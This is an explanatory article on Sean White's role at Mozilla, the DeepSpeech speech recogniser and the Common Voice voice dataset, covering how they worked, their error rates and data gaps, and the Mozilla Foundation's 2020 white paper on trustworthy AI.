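# Sean White, Mozilla's open speech projects and its trustworthy AI agenda

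## Sean White's role at Mozilla and the basics of speech recognition

Sean White is a computer scientist who led research and development at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, in the late 2010s. Engineers in White's group wrote DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, and helped to start Common Voice, a public collection of voice recordings that volunteers donate. In 2020 Mozilla's non-profit parent, the Mozilla Foundation, published a white paper on what it called trustworthy AI. Since March 2024 White has run Inflection AI, the company that makes the chatbot Pi.

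White's own research was in two fields other than speech: augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the physical world, and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Semi Permanent's conference biography, *Dr. Sean White*, lists a doctorate in computer science from Columbia University and award-winning work on software that identifies plant species with a mobile device's camera. White later founded a research group at Nokia that worked on wearable devices and augmented reality, and then BrightSky Labs, a start-up that made creative tools using machine learning.

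### Titles and dates

White joined Mozilla in April 2016 as vice president of technology strategy. Mozilla's *Welcome Sean White, Vice President of Technology Strategy* (11 April 2016) describes a largely advisory role that did not include speech or AI. He was to guide and consult on strategic projects across the organisation, beginning with virtual reality, augmented reality and connected devices.

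The later titles are harder to date because Mozilla seems to have announced neither. In December 2017 the technology news site Slashdot still used the 2016 title in *Mozilla Releases Open Source Speech Recognition Model, Massive Voice Dataset*. By 3 April 2018 White was senior vice president, Emerging Technologies, the title Price (2018) gave him when quoting his blog in *Mozilla's Latest Version of Firefox Is Made for VR*. By 19 September he was "chief R&D officer", the title used in The Star's *Mozilla launches VR web browser* (2018) and in a press release from HTC VIVE (2019) the following January. The last promotion therefore probably fell between April and September 2018. Mozilla did publicise other promotions in this period. *Setting the stage for our next chapter*, its post looking back on 2017, named a new chief operating officer and a new chief product officer, but not White.

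Mozilla launched Common Voice in July 2017 and released the first version of DeepSpeech that November, apparently before White held either of the later titles. White announced the November release in a first-person post for Mozilla (2017), which is good evidence that White was responsible for the work at the time. Biographies tend to obscure this sequence. Semi Permanent's, for instance, lists everything White did at Mozilla under the final title.

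The date of White's departure is even less clear. It fell between early 2020 and March 2024, and no announcement from Mozilla narrows that range. White appeared on a podcast as chief R&D officer in November 2019, according to Products That Count's *Mozilla Chief R&D Officer on Creating People Focused Tech Products* (2019), and had the same title in SXSW's *Sean White*, a speaker listing for the 2020 festival. The SXSW listing may have been out of date, since it calls White "most recently" the founder of BrightSky Labs, four years after the move to Mozilla. AWE's *Sean White*, a listing for an augmented-reality conference, still used the Mozilla title in 2021, but its wording is identical to that on the 2019 page, so it adds little evidence. Earth Species Project's *Sean White*, an undated biography from White's years at Inflection, describes the Mozilla role as "former".

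### What Emerging Technologies worked on

The group that White led, Emerging Technologies, was Mozilla's research and development organisation. Kaiser (2018), a volunteer who gave talks about Mozilla, described it as several teams for different technologies and gave "Mozilla Research" as its other name. Most of those teams had little to do with AI:

- Rust, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors, and Servo, an experimental browser engine written in it.
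- AV1, a format for compressing video, and WebAssembly, a way of running fast compiled programs inside a browser.
- Mixed reality, Mozilla's term for virtual and augmented reality together. This team made Firefox Reality, a browser for headsets, and Hubs, a service for meeting in shared 3D spaces.
- WebThings, at first called Project Things, which aimed to connect household devices without a central company in control.
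- Speech and machine learning, the home of DeepSpeech.

Speech and machine learning was one of seven research areas on Mozilla Research's menu. Speech was also a small part of White's public writing. Of the eight posts collected in Mozilla's *Sean White*, six concern virtual or augmented reality and one concerns speech. The eighth, Mozilla's *Create, test, innovate, repeat* (2018), introduced a website for experimental projects and featured five of them. Three were in mixed reality, and only Common Voice was about speech. These counts reflect what Mozilla chose to publicise, not how it spent its money, but staffing also suggests that speech was a small part of its work. Four engineers, with a fifth for the first six months, built the first DeepSpeech release in a little under a year.

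Semi Permanent's biography credits White with building the Emerging Technologies organisation and delivering its technologies. The credit is fair for the organisation but less fair for all of its technologies, since Rust reached its first stable release in May 2015, eleven months before White arrived. MozillaWiki's *Emerging Technologies* lists Rust and Servo as projects that the group "carried forward", and separately lists Hubs and a browser translation engine as the group's own. White did reshape some of what the group inherited. In March 2018, Servo (2018) announced that its engineers would join the mixed reality team, because Mozilla expected headsets to move from dedicated gamers and businesses to ordinary consumers.

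### The Corporation and the Foundation

Two organisations share the Mozilla name. The Mozilla Corporation, which employed White, makes Firefox and other products. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit, owns the Corporation, runs advocacy campaigns and fellowships, and awards grants. Each has its own board of directors.

They also differ greatly in size. In its annual report, Mozilla (2020) put the Corporation's 2019 revenue from royalties, subscriptions and advertising at $465 million. Most of the Corporation's income came from search engines that pay for a place in Firefox. That year the Foundation received $15.9 million from the Corporation for use of the trademark and raised $11.7 million in donations and grants. It spent about $10.4 million on fellowships, awards and similar support, and $4.9 million on advocacy. The Foundation could fund people and publish arguments about AI on this budget,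 but the Corporation had the engineers to build and ship software.

Press coverage, and often Mozilla itself, used the name "Mozilla" for both the Corporation and the Foundation, which makes it easy to credit the wrong one. DeepSpeech came from a research team at the Corporation. Becca Ricks and Mark Surman of the Foundation wrote the white paper on trustworthy AI, and Surman, the Foundation's executive director, described the trustworthy AI programme in the annual report as a matter of research, grants and advocacy. Mitchell Baker was both chief executive of the Corporation and chair of the Foundation, and the two staffs could easily have shared ideas. Still, White's senior post at the Corporation is not evidence that he contributed to the Foundation's publications, and the white paper does not name him as a contributor.

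### The layoffs of August 2020

On 11 August 2020 Baker announced that the Corporation would cut about 250 jobs. The annual report later listed just over 775 remaining employees, so roughly a quarter of the workforce left. In a public Mozilla post, Baker blamed the pandemic's effect on revenue but added that the company had lacked the right structure for creating new products. In a longer message to staff, Baker said the Corporation would close its Taipei office, move about 60 more people between teams, and spend less on developer tools, internal tools and new features for the platform underneath Firefox.

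Research close to a product fared better than other research. Baker placed Hubs and WebAssembly in a new product organisation, alongside the reading app Pocket and a paid privacy service. By contrast, the layoffs took "all the Servo engineers", according to Paul Rouget, who had built a Servo browser for Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset (Rouget, in *Goodbye Mozilla*). Former employees told SecurityWeek that the cuts also reached security staff.

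In her message, Baker did not mention White or the speech team, but she promised a new applied machine learning team to help Mozilla's products include machine learning features. That is a narrower purpose than building an open speech recogniser for outside developers to use.

### How a speech recogniser learns

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. Earlier systems depended on parts that specialists prepared by hand, such as dictionaries of how each word sounds. DeepSpeech belongs to a later type that learns the whole conversion from recordings paired with written transcripts. Reuben Morais, an engineer on the team, explained the procedure in Mozilla's *A Journey to <10% Word Error Rate*.

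The software first divides the audio into short slices and measures the sound in each. It feeds these measurements into a neural network, a long chain of calculations governed by millions of adjustable numbers. For each slice, the network outputs a probability for every letter of the alphabet. These probabilities are useless at first because the adjustable numbers start out arbitrary. During training, the software compares the probabilities with the transcript and shifts the numbers slightly to make the correct text more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection of recordings many times.

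One difficulty is that a transcript gives the words but not their timing. Nobody has marked the slice at which the "c" in "cat" ends and the "a" begins. DeepSpeech dealt with this through a method called connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, which considers every possible timing at once. The network may put out a letter or a "blank" for each slice, and a fixed rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that c-c-a-t-t and c-a-a-blank-t both become "cat". The probability of a transcript is the sum over all the sequences that reduce to it:

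P(transcript | audio) = Σ over matching sequences of (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)

Here p₁ is the probability the network assigns to the sequence's first symbol in the first slice, and so on up to the last slice, T. Suppose a recording has two slices and its transcript is the single letter "a". The network assigns "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first slice and 0.5 in the second, and assigns the rest to the blank. Three sequences reduce to "a": a-a (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30), a-blank (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30) and blank-a (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20). The total is 0.80, and training pushes it towards 1. Ordinary transcripts can be used for training because no one has to mark which slice the letter fell in.

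A speech recogniser cannot always identify a word from its sound alone. Morais gives the example of a sentence that begins "the cat has tiny", where "paws" and "pause" sound the same. A second component, a language model, scores how likely each candidate is as English, and the recogniser combines that score with the evidence from the audio. Such models learn from plain text, which is plentiful.

Transcribed speech is hard to obtain in the quantity that a system like DeepSpeech requires, which Morais put at thousands of hours. Morais judged that obtaining and preparing the recordings can take at least as much work as writing the software. The team downloaded the free collections and bought commercial ones, then asked public broadcasters and university language departments for any transcribed recordings in their archives. This more than doubled the supply, and the first release drew on about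 3,000 hours. The method was free because the Chinese technology company Baidu had published it. The team also bought its own computing hardware and spent a long time finding settings that the published papers left out, but the lack of data was the hardest obstacle for a newcomer to overcome through skill.

Training data for speech recognition needs a variety of voices as well as many hours of speech. A network is worse at recognizing voices unlike those it was trained on, and more hours from the same kinds of speakers would do little to fix that. White made this point in Mozilla's November 2017 announcement, saying that existing services often failed to understand people with different accents and that many understood men better than women, which White attributed to biases in the training data.

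### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is its word error rate. To compute it, software lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and counts the fewest changes needed to turn one into the other. These changes are substitutions, where the recogniser put a wrong word in place of the right one; deletions, where it left a word out; and insertions, where it added a word nobody spoke.

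Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a speaker reads this sentence of 20 words: "The volunteer read a short sentence into the microphone and then listened to a recording that another person had made." The recogniser writes "red" for "read" and omits "then". With one substitution and one deletion, the rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 20, or 10%. If the recogniser had also inserted a word, the rate would be 15%. Because insertions add to the errors but not to the words spoken, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

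The formula counts all mistakes equally, so dropping "not" from a medical instruction counts the same as dropping "the". The result also depends on counting rules, such as whether punctuation is ignored, which companies have not always disclosed. When a reader complained about this in a comment on Morais's article, Morais replied with a link to the code that DeepSpeech used.

The error rate also depends on whose speech is in the test. For example, a recogniser might have an error rate of 5% for speakers it handles well and 35% for speakers with an unfamiliar accent. If 90% of the words in the test come from the first group and 10% from the second, the overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%. A developer could truthfully advertise a rate below 10% even though the product gets about one word in three wrong for some users.

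## Common Voice and DeepSpeech

### White's case for open voice data

In an interview for The Verge's July 2017 article *Mozilla is crowdsourcing voice recognition to make AI work for the people*, White explained why Mozilla wanted people to donate their voices. He was then vice president of emerging technology. White feared that control of speech recognition "could end up in just a few hands". Large companies, he said, "can just filter everything coming in" to their services, while everyone else has to find another source of recordings. Better data also makes a better product, which draws more users, who supply more data.

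White's colleague Daniel Kessler wrote in Mozilla's *Raising Our Common Voice For The Web* (2017) that even limited collections of speech could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Developers could instead rent a finished recogniser from a company such as Google or IBM. *How Could You Use a Speech Interface?*, a Mozilla post from the same summer, put the price at roughly one cent per request. At that rate, a million requests a day would cost an app's developer about $10,000 daily.

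White's second concern was bias. In Mozilla's November 2017 announcement, he blamed training data for poor recognition of some accents and of women, and hoped that donors from many backgrounds would create "a globally representative dataset". Mozilla responded to both problems with a free recogniser and a data commons, a shared pool of data that anyone may use.

### How Common Voice works

In Common Voice, one volunteer reads aloud a sentence shown on a screen, and others listen to the recording and vote on whether it matches the text. Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019) reported in *Common Voice* that two votes in favour make a clip valid and two against make it invalid, so no clip needs more than three votes. Only valid clips enter the official sets for training and testing speech recognisers. Each speaker appears in only one of those sets, because a recogniser tested on voices from its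 own training would seem more accurate than it is.

For languages with more than 500,000 Wikipedia articles, software extracts the sentences from those articles. Volunteers can add others, and two out of three reviewers must approve each one. Link (2020) reported in *Inside the Crowdsourced Quest for Inclusive Voice AI* that a German student contributed a whole novel, which supplied 11,000 sentences. A community that wants to add a language must translate the website and gather 5,000 sentences before recording can start.

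Wikipedia supplied 93% of the English sentences in Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026). One of them is "Pus collects in the renal pelvis and causes distension of the kidney", which is unlike most of what people say to a phone. In September 2025 Mozilla published a separate collection, Spontaneous Speech, in which volunteers answer questions in their own words.

Speakers can choose to state their age, sex and accent. White told The Verge that these details would help Mozilla avoid bias. Mozilla releases the recordings under CC0, a Creative Commons notice by which an owner gives up copyright, so a student can train a speech recogniser on them without paying or asking permission. Google can use them too, in addition to its own recordings. The free recordings therefore make entry cheaper for newcomers without taking anything away from the largest companies.

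Ten people wrote the 2019 paper on the system. Six had Mozilla addresses: Rosana Ardila, Megan Branson, Kelly Davis, Reuben Morais, Lindsay Saunders and Gregor Weber. Branson oversaw much of the website's design. Michael Henretty, a co-author, wrote about the first release for Mozilla. The paper's acknowledgements name George Roter, Gheorghe Railean, Rubén Martín and Jane Scowcroft, along with the volunteers. White is not listed as an author or in the acknowledgements, which is consistent with his sponsoring and publicising the work as an executive.

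### Growth and the reasons people gave

The first release held 500 hours of English from about 20,000 people. By February 2019 the collection had grown to almost 1,400 hours in 18 languages from more than 42,000 people, as Roter wrote in Mozilla's *Sharing our Common Voices* (2019). In 2021 it passed 10,000 hours, the long-term goal reported four years earlier in The Register's *Mozilla releases voice dataset and transcription engine*. In December 2025, the latest date with full totals, the collection held 38,932 hours in 289 languages, according to Mozilla's *Release live* (2025). Volunteers had validated 25,886 of those hours. The June 2026 release added another 598 hours and four languages, according to Mozilla's announcement of it, also titled *Release live*, which gives no new total.

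Published counts of contributors from around the end of 2020 and from 2021 conflict. In April 2021, VentureBeat reported more than 164,000 contributors to a collection of about 9,000 hours. A few months later, Neowin's *Nvidia and Mozilla release the latest version of the Common Voice Dataset* reported 182,000 voices after 25% growth, which implies only about 146,000 at the previous release. The counts may differ because VentureBeat used a running total from the website while Neowin counted the voices in the published files.

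The amount of speech Common Voice has in a language does not simply depend on the size of that language's market. By Mozilla's count, Catalan had 3,891 hours in March 2026 and English had 3,766. Pashto, which has more than 60 million speakers, grew from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,768.7 in 2025 (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026). But volunteers had checked only about 35% of the Pashto recordings, so much of that growth was not yet ready for training.

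White had doubted that people would donate recordings out of principle alone. He told The Verge that a data commons had to give them some other motive, and he proposed personalisation, in which the recogniser would work better for people who had contributed recordings. The Verge objected that large companies could make the same offer. Amazon, for example, could ask users whom Alexa misunderstood to read a ten-minute script. Companies could also pay for the data they lacked, as Google was already doing through contractors who paid Reddit users with particular accents for recordings. White acknowledged that Common Voice had no answer to many of these questions.

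The objection about money has held up well. For *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), Veliche, Huang and colleagues at Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record voice commands and collected the speakers' age, gender, ethnicity and other details. A company with a budget can choose whom to recruit, but an open website depends largely on who volunteers. Meta released the recordings publicly, though, so its spending also gave outsiders more data to use.

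Personalisation turned out to matter less than White expected. Common Voice pools its recordings, and people contributed even though nothing in its published design gives donors a recogniser adjusted to their own voice. Branson's team showed paper mock-ups to passers-by in Taipei and found that people would take part because they wanted speech technology to include more speakers. Institutions also helped. Germany's development ministry backed work on Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, and the Kinyarwanda recordings grew from about one hour in 2019 to 2,260 hours in 2021.

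### How DeepSpeech turns sound into text

DeepSpeech follows a design that researchers at Baidu published in 2014. For each short slice of audio, the software calculates 26 numbers that summarise the sound. The network receives these numbers along with those for the nine slices before and the nine after, which makes 19 × 26 = 494 inputs. Three layers process the inputs, and a recurrent layer then carries information from one slice to the next, which gives the network a memory of the surrounding speech. The final layers produce the letter probabilities that CTC uses in training.

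To produce text, the software keeps a number of candidate transcripts as it moves through the audio and ranks them by a combined score:

Score = log P(text | audio) + α × log P(text) + β × number of words

The first term measures how well the text fits the sound. The second is the language model's score. The third offsets the language model's bias towards short transcripts. In the last stable release, Mozilla set α to about 0.93 and β to about 1.18. If the language model rates "paws" 100 times as likely as "pause" after "the cat has tiny", the decoder would wrongly choose "pause" only if the sound made it more than 100^0.93, or about 73, times as likely as "paws".

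Morais and the other engineers first tried to correct the network's output afterwards, much as a spell checker would. That was not accurate enough, so they built the language model into the search. The word error rate fell from 16% to 6.5%, close to the 5.83% that Baidu had reported for human listeners. Morais credited another engineer, Tilman Kamp, with getting the training to run across several machines.

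### Why the error rate rose

The 6.5% came from LibriSpeech's "test-clean" set, which consists of clear recordings of people reading audiobooks. Mozilla used the same test for later versions:

| Version | Year | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2017 | 6.5% |
| 0.3 | 2018 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 2019 | 7.5% |
| 0.7 | 2020 | 5.97% |
| 0.9 | 2020 | 7.06% |

The first figure overstated DeepSpeech's accuracy. In *Benchmark results with v0.3.0?*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, a project member explained that the team had accidentally included the test transcripts in the text used to build the language model. The model therefore favoured the exact sentences used in the test. The team removed the transcripts for version 0.2. White's announcement that DeepSpeech was approaching human accuracy relied on this flawed test, though he made it before the team had publicly corrected the error.

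The other cause was a deliberate change to the network. The 2017 version read each recording both forwards and backwards, so it could not begin much of its work until the speaker had finished. Morais explained in Mozilla's *Streaming RNNs in TensorFlow* (2018) that the team replaced it with a network that only reads forwards and can transcribe live. The model shrank from 468 MB to 180 MB, and the time a laptop processor needed to transcribe a three-second clip fell from nine seconds to 1.5. The developer on the forum named the smaller model as a reason for the higher error rate, but did not say how much of the rise came from it and how much from removing the test sentences.

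Later versions recovered most of the accuracy and were easier to run. For version 0.6, the team stored the network's numbers less precisely, which cut the English model from 188 MB to 47 MB. It ran faster than real time on one core of a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, according to Mozilla's *DeepSpeech 0.6*. Version 0.7 reached an error rate of 5.97%, close to the human figure on this test, according to Mozilla's *DeepSpeech 0.7.3*.

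The last stable version, 0.9.3, was slightly worse at 7.06%, according to Mozilla's *Releases*. The team had trained it further on recordings with added background noise, echo and other distortions. Such training may make a recogniser more reliable in noisy rooms but less accurate on clean audio, although Mozilla did not give this as the reason. Press reports in 2021 still quoted 7.5% for the newest models, but that figure was for version 0.6.

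Running on a small device also helped protect users' privacy, since their voices did not have to leave the machine. Te Hiku Media in New Zealand used the open code to build a recogniser for Māori, and Iara Health, a Brazilian start-up, used it to train its own Portuguese models so that doctors could dictate reports on scans.

### Who is missing from Common Voice

Women are heavily outnumbered in the English recordings. In December 2020, Link reported that 47% of contributors identified as male and 14% as female. In March 2026, men had recorded 43% of the clips and women 18%, and most of the rest came from speakers who had not stated a gender. Women had recorded 29% of the clips with a stated gender. The 2020 and 2026 figures may not count the same thing, but any improvement has been modest. Older speakers are also scarce, with people who gave their age as 70 or over having recorded less than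 1% of the clips.

Some accents in Common Voice are represented by very few people. In the March 2026 collection, only 267 speakers recorded the 68,091 clips labelled as Scottish English, an average of 255 each, compared with 52 for United States English. A recogniser trained on the Scottish clips would have plenty of speech to learn from, but from a narrow range of speakers.

Other gaps are hard to measure. Markl and McNulty (2022) pointed out in *Language technology practitioners as language managers* that Common Voice did not record race or ethnicity and had no accent label for African American English. On the March 2026 list, the only label that fits is "other". Common Voice's data therefore cannot show how well it covers one of the groups that commercial recognisers serve worst. Link cited a Stanford University study in which systems from five large companies misidentified Black speakers'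 words nearly twice as often as white speakers' words.

White's claim that many services understood men better than women also needs qualifying. Markl and McNulty report that the same Stanford research found more errors for men. They also cite a 2021 study of read speech in which recognisers trained on few women did worse for women, and adding women's recordings improved results for women without harming those for men. White was therefore wrong about the direction of the gap in some leading products, but the 2021 study supports his explanation that the mix of voices in the training data matters.

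### Did recognition improve?

The best evidence of a benefit comes from languages that had little or no open speech data. Ardila and colleagues trained DeepSpeech on Common Voice recordings in twelve languages, including Welsh, Irish and Kabyle. For most of them, these were the first published results for a recogniser that learns the whole conversion from sound to text. The researchers measured errors by letter instead of by word. The recognisers were still far from reliable, but starting from parts of the English model instead of from nothing cut the error rate by an average of six percentage points. The gain was largest for Chuvash, a language of Russia, where the rate fell from 48% to 27%, and absent for German, where it stayed at 44%.

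In *What shall we do with an hour of data?*, Tyers and Meyer (2021) went on to train recognisers for 31 languages using Coqui STT, a successor to DeepSpeech. Each language had between half an hour and twelve hours of training speech, and in several a single person had supplied all of it. Even with a language model, most of the recognisers got between a third and three-quarters of the words wrong on ordinary sentences. They worked much better with a restricted vocabulary. When the Basque recogniser had to choose only among the ten digits, "yes" and "no", its word error rate was 3.9%, which could be good enough for a telephone menu.

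Markl and McNulty cite two studies from 2020 that found higher error rates for DeepSpeech on Indian English and African American English than on mainstream American English. Mozilla also warned of "a bias towards US male accents" in its notes for version 0.9.3. Markl and McNulty describe DeepSpeech as trained on Common Voice, but Mozilla's English models were also trained on LibriSpeech, two collections of telephone calls and about 1,700 hours of American public radio. The errors therefore do not show that Common Voice failed to help. Testing that would require training the same recogniser with and without the Common Voice recordings and comparing the results for each accent.

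### The end of DeepSpeech and the move to the Foundation

In April 2021, eight months after the layoffs at the Corporation, Mozilla announced that it would stop developing DeepSpeech. It planned to publish a guide for outside developers and to fund projects that used the software. On the same day, Nvidia committed $1.5 million to Common Voice, which moved to the Mozilla Foundation. The Foundation had already used both projects as examples in its white paper on trustworthy AI.

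The Foundation's Mark Surman told VentureBeat that others now offered good open-source recognisers, while many languages and accents still lacked data. Mozilla would therefore invest "in voice data sets rather than our own speech engine". White had similarly named a lack of data in 2017 as one reason there were few competing services. The decision also meant giving up Mozilla's plan to use its recogniser in Firefox. As late as December 2019, Morais had told a reader that the team was still working towards this but had nothing concrete to share.

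Common Voice gained staff and funders under the Foundation. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Common Voice adds 16 new languages and 4600 new hours* names Jenny Zhang as lead engineer and Hillary Juma as community manager. It also reports $3.4 million in funding for work in East Africa from the Gates Foundation and the German and British governments' development programmes.

In 2017 White wrote that anyone could download the Common Voice recordings. Since October 2025 the Mozilla Foundation has distributed them only through Mozilla Data Collective, a platform that requires users to create an account and accept its terms. The English recordings remain under CC0, but under their datasheet, users may not reshare them or try to identify speakers. CC0 does not ban sharing, so that restriction presumably comes from the platform's terms. Although the ban on identifying speakers protects donors, the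 collection is less of a commons than the one White described because users may not reshare it.

Mozilla Data Collective also hosts recordings from other groups, which can choose their own licences and charge for access, as a speaker from the project explained in Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*. In 2017, White had asked whether "the people who are creating the data also benefit", and hoped their reward would be better speech recognition. The platform instead offers them control and possibly payment. In December 2025, for example, Mozilla announced two collections in Dholuo, a language of Kenya. One contained the usual Common Voice recordings under CC0, and the other, whose collection the researcher Lilian Wanzare supervised, had a different licence.

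## Mozilla's 2020 white paper on trustworthy AI

When the Mozilla Foundation took over Common Voice in April 2021, it had been working on AI for more than two years, mostly through advocacy and grants. It set out its aims in *Creating Trustworthy AI*, a white paper released as a draft in May 2020 and in final form that December. In a launch post for Mozilla, Surman described the paper as "more like an action plan" than traditional research.

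### How the Foundation chose its theme

The Foundation set out in 2016 to build a movement for a healthier internet. A review in September 2018 found that plan too broad and called for a specific, measurable goal. Staff drew up a shortlist of four, according to Mozilla's *Foundation/AI*, a wiki page that records the process. In November they recommended "better machine decision making" to the board and announced it publicly. By March 2019 they had renamed the goal "trustworthy AI", and in April they narrowed it to consumer technology.

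The Foundation pursued this goal through advocacy partly because Mozilla had little AI technology of its own. In an early post, Surman praised DeepSpeech and Common Voice for showing that open, collaborative AI was possible, but called Mozilla's work on AI technology "modest at this point". The Foundation could cite the speech projects as an example, but its agenda did not originate with them.

The Mozilla Foundation invited comments on the May 2020 draft until September, and after about two months it published a summary of the criticism so far. Readers wanted more about racial justice and more examples from outside Europe and North America. Data scientists objected that bias comes from the way teams build and test a model as well as from its data. A team that aims for 99.99% success, for example, accepts in advance that the model will fail 0.01% of people. The same objection applies to White's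 2017 claim that speech recognisers failed some speakers because of their training data.

Other readers asked whether some AI systems should exist at all. The Mozilla Foundation accepted this point in *Creating Trustworthy AI*, a shortened version of the paper from the same year. It made less progress in broadening the paper's geographic range, and the final paper still lists its reliance on European and American examples as a limitation.

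### Who wrote the paper

Becca Ricks and Mark Surman wrote the final version. The paper's web page, Mozilla Foundation's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020), lists 21 collaborators, including some from the Corporation but not White. One collaborator, Jane Polak Scowcroft, appears to be the Jane Scowcroft whom the Common Voice researchers thanked in their 2019 paper, so at least one person probably contributed to both the speech work and the white paper.

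The Foundation's posts about the draft do not mention White either. In its summary of the criticism, the Foundation thanked outside organisations, Mozilla fellows, and the Corporation's policy and Firefox machine learning teams, but not the speech team. No known public statement by White discusses the white paper or the Foundation's AI agenda. White may have commented privately, since the Foundation also thanked "countless" unnamed staff, but there is no evidence that any of the paper's ideas came from White.

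### What Mozilla meant by "trustworthy"

In the final paper, the Mozilla Foundation defined trustworthy AI as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and that considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. It took the term from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. The group's 2019 guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. These include human agency, accountability and well-being, as well as technical robustness and safety, which Mozilla's definition does not mention.

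Mozilla's definition of trustworthy AI became weaker between the draft and the final paper. The version on its wiki in early 2020 required accountability for any harm AI caused, and covered how people used a system as well as the system itself. The final definition only requires technology to "consider" accountability.

Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* sets out the paper's two principles, agency and accountability. Agency means that developers design AI to give people control, with attention to privacy, transparency and well-being. Accountability means that companies face consequences when their systems discriminate, abuse data or make people unsafe. In Mozilla's *Request for comment*, the post that introduced the draft, Surman called agency proactive and accountability reactive. On a video site, agency might mean a setting that lets viewers see why the site recommended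 a video and turn such recommendations off. Accountability might mean a fine if the recommendations broke the law. Mozilla wanted both because careful design cannot prevent every harm, and penalties usually come after the harm.

### The problems it covered

The paper's web page lists eight problems with the way companies develop AI:

- Only a few large companies have the resources to build it.
- Developers often collect and share personal data invasively.
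- Biased data and models lead to discrimination.
- Companies reveal too little about their systems for others to hold them accountable.
- Companies release products quickly without questioning the values built into them.
- The industry exploits workers and natural resources.
- AI's energy use worsens climate change.
- Attackers can exploit AI systems.

The shortened version has only seven because it combines climate change with the exploitation of workers and the environment. The different groupings probably explain why Surman's launch post refers to "eight big challenges".

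The last problem appears under the heading "safety and security", which Ricks and Surman used for attacks by "bad actors". Many AI researchers would read the phrase more broadly, to include the risk that people could lose control of an advanced AI system. Ricks and Surman left that risk out and focused on harms that AI was already causing or could soon cause in ordinary products.

Ricks and Surman also limited the paper to consumer technology, which they defined as general-purpose internet products and services for a wide audience. Their examples ranged from social media and search engines to lending and hiring software. Police facial recognition, government surveillance and autonomous weapons were outside the paper's focus, though the Foundation said it supported other groups working on them. Ricks and Surman argued that new technology often becomes normal in consumer products before governments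 adopt it, so pressure on the consumer market could influence public uses too.

This boundary had confused some readers of the draft, and the Foundation's own examples show why. Amazon sold Ring video doorbells to households but shared footage from them with police departments, so a consumer product also served as a police surveillance tool.

### Four routes to change

The Foundation called its plan a theory of change, meaning an account of which steps should lead to the result it wanted. It proposed four routes, and Mozilla Foundation's *The Path Forward* lists four desired outcomes under each. The shortened version gives examples of what Mozilla was already doing:

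| Route | An outcome Mozilla wanted | An example of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Change industry norms | Employers seek out engineers with training in trustworthy AI | Ethics teaching for computer science students at 17 US universities |
| Build new technology and products | Developers have trustworthy components to build on | The Data Futures Lab, which funds new ways of governing data |
| Raise consumer demand | People choose products partly by how trustworthy they are | Privacy Not Included, a buyer's guide |
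| Improve laws and incentives | Governments gain the skills to regulate AI | Fellows drafting model rules for government purchases of AI |

Ricks and Surman thought all four had to advance together, a view they based on the history of the web browser. In their account, regulators restrained Microsoft's use of Windows to promote Internet Explorer, open-source developers created Firefox, and web developers adopted common standards. Consumers then switched to the new browsers and to the websites that worked in them.

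The comparison with Firefox's challenge to Internet Explorer is less encouraging than Mozilla intended. Dissatisfied Internet Explorer users could switch to Firefox, but Mozilla had no equivalent AI product to offer in 2020. In the shortened version of the paper, the Mozilla Foundation conceded that trustworthy design had yet to reach consumer products at scale. In the paper's conclusion, it said that demonstrating such products was the most important contribution Mozilla could make. That task depended largely on the Mozilla Corporation, which had made deep job cuts that August.

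### DeepSpeech and Common Voice in the paper

Ricks and Surman mentioned both speech projects in the same conclusion, as part of a plan for new approaches to data governance. They called the projects "building blocks" that anyone could use and improve, and described Common Voice as a data commons. They also called both projects "text-to-speech" efforts, although DeepSpeech converts speech to text. Such a basic error suggests that nobody from the speech team checked the passage closely.

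In the shortened version, the Foundation names only Common Voice as a building block. This proved safer, since Mozilla announced the end of DeepSpeech's development four months after publishing the final paper.

Common Voice also fit the plan awkwardly. Ricks and Surman wanted to fund data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it comes from, and data co-ops, in which members make decisions together. Both give contributors a continuing say. Common Voice volunteers had little say over who used their recordings, because Mozilla released them for anyone to use for any purpose. The project served the paper's aim of helping small developers compete with large companies, but did much less for its aim of giving people control over their data.

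### Money and campaigns

In the launch post, Surman wrote that Mozilla had decided to focus its movement-building spending, more than $20 million a year, on trustworthy AI. An archived Mozilla planning page gives a lower share, about 60% of the programme's resources. On a budget of $20 million, that would be about $12 million a year, though the share may have risen by the end of 2020. By May 2020 Mozilla had invested about $4 million in art projects and fellowships that explored AI's effects on society.

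Mozilla's best-known campaign pressed YouTube to stop recommending misinformation. Before the 2019 European elections, Mozilla also worked with Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth to urge Facebook to make political advertising easier for outsiders to examine. Such campaigns are hard to run without access to a company's software or data, so Mozilla planned to gather evidence from users. One of its draft targets for 2020 was for 25,000 people to share stories, browsing data or similar information.

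Other targets for that year included 3 million page views and 75,000 new subscribers. These figures would measure how many people Mozilla reached, but not whether any company had changed its products. The Foundation also aimed to raise $3 million for work on data stewardship. With partner foundations, it was developing the Data Futures Lab and a European AI Fund to support projects and groups outside Mozilla.

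### Is trust the right word?

Two prominent critics had rejected the idea of trusting AI before Mozilla published its paper. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, argued in *No One Should Trust AI* (2018) that trust is a relationship between peers, and that AI is a product whose makers should answer for it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was a member of the European expert group whose term Mozilla borrowed. In a 2019 article for the German newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, he argued that only people can be trustworthy, and called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" and a marketing story invented by industry.

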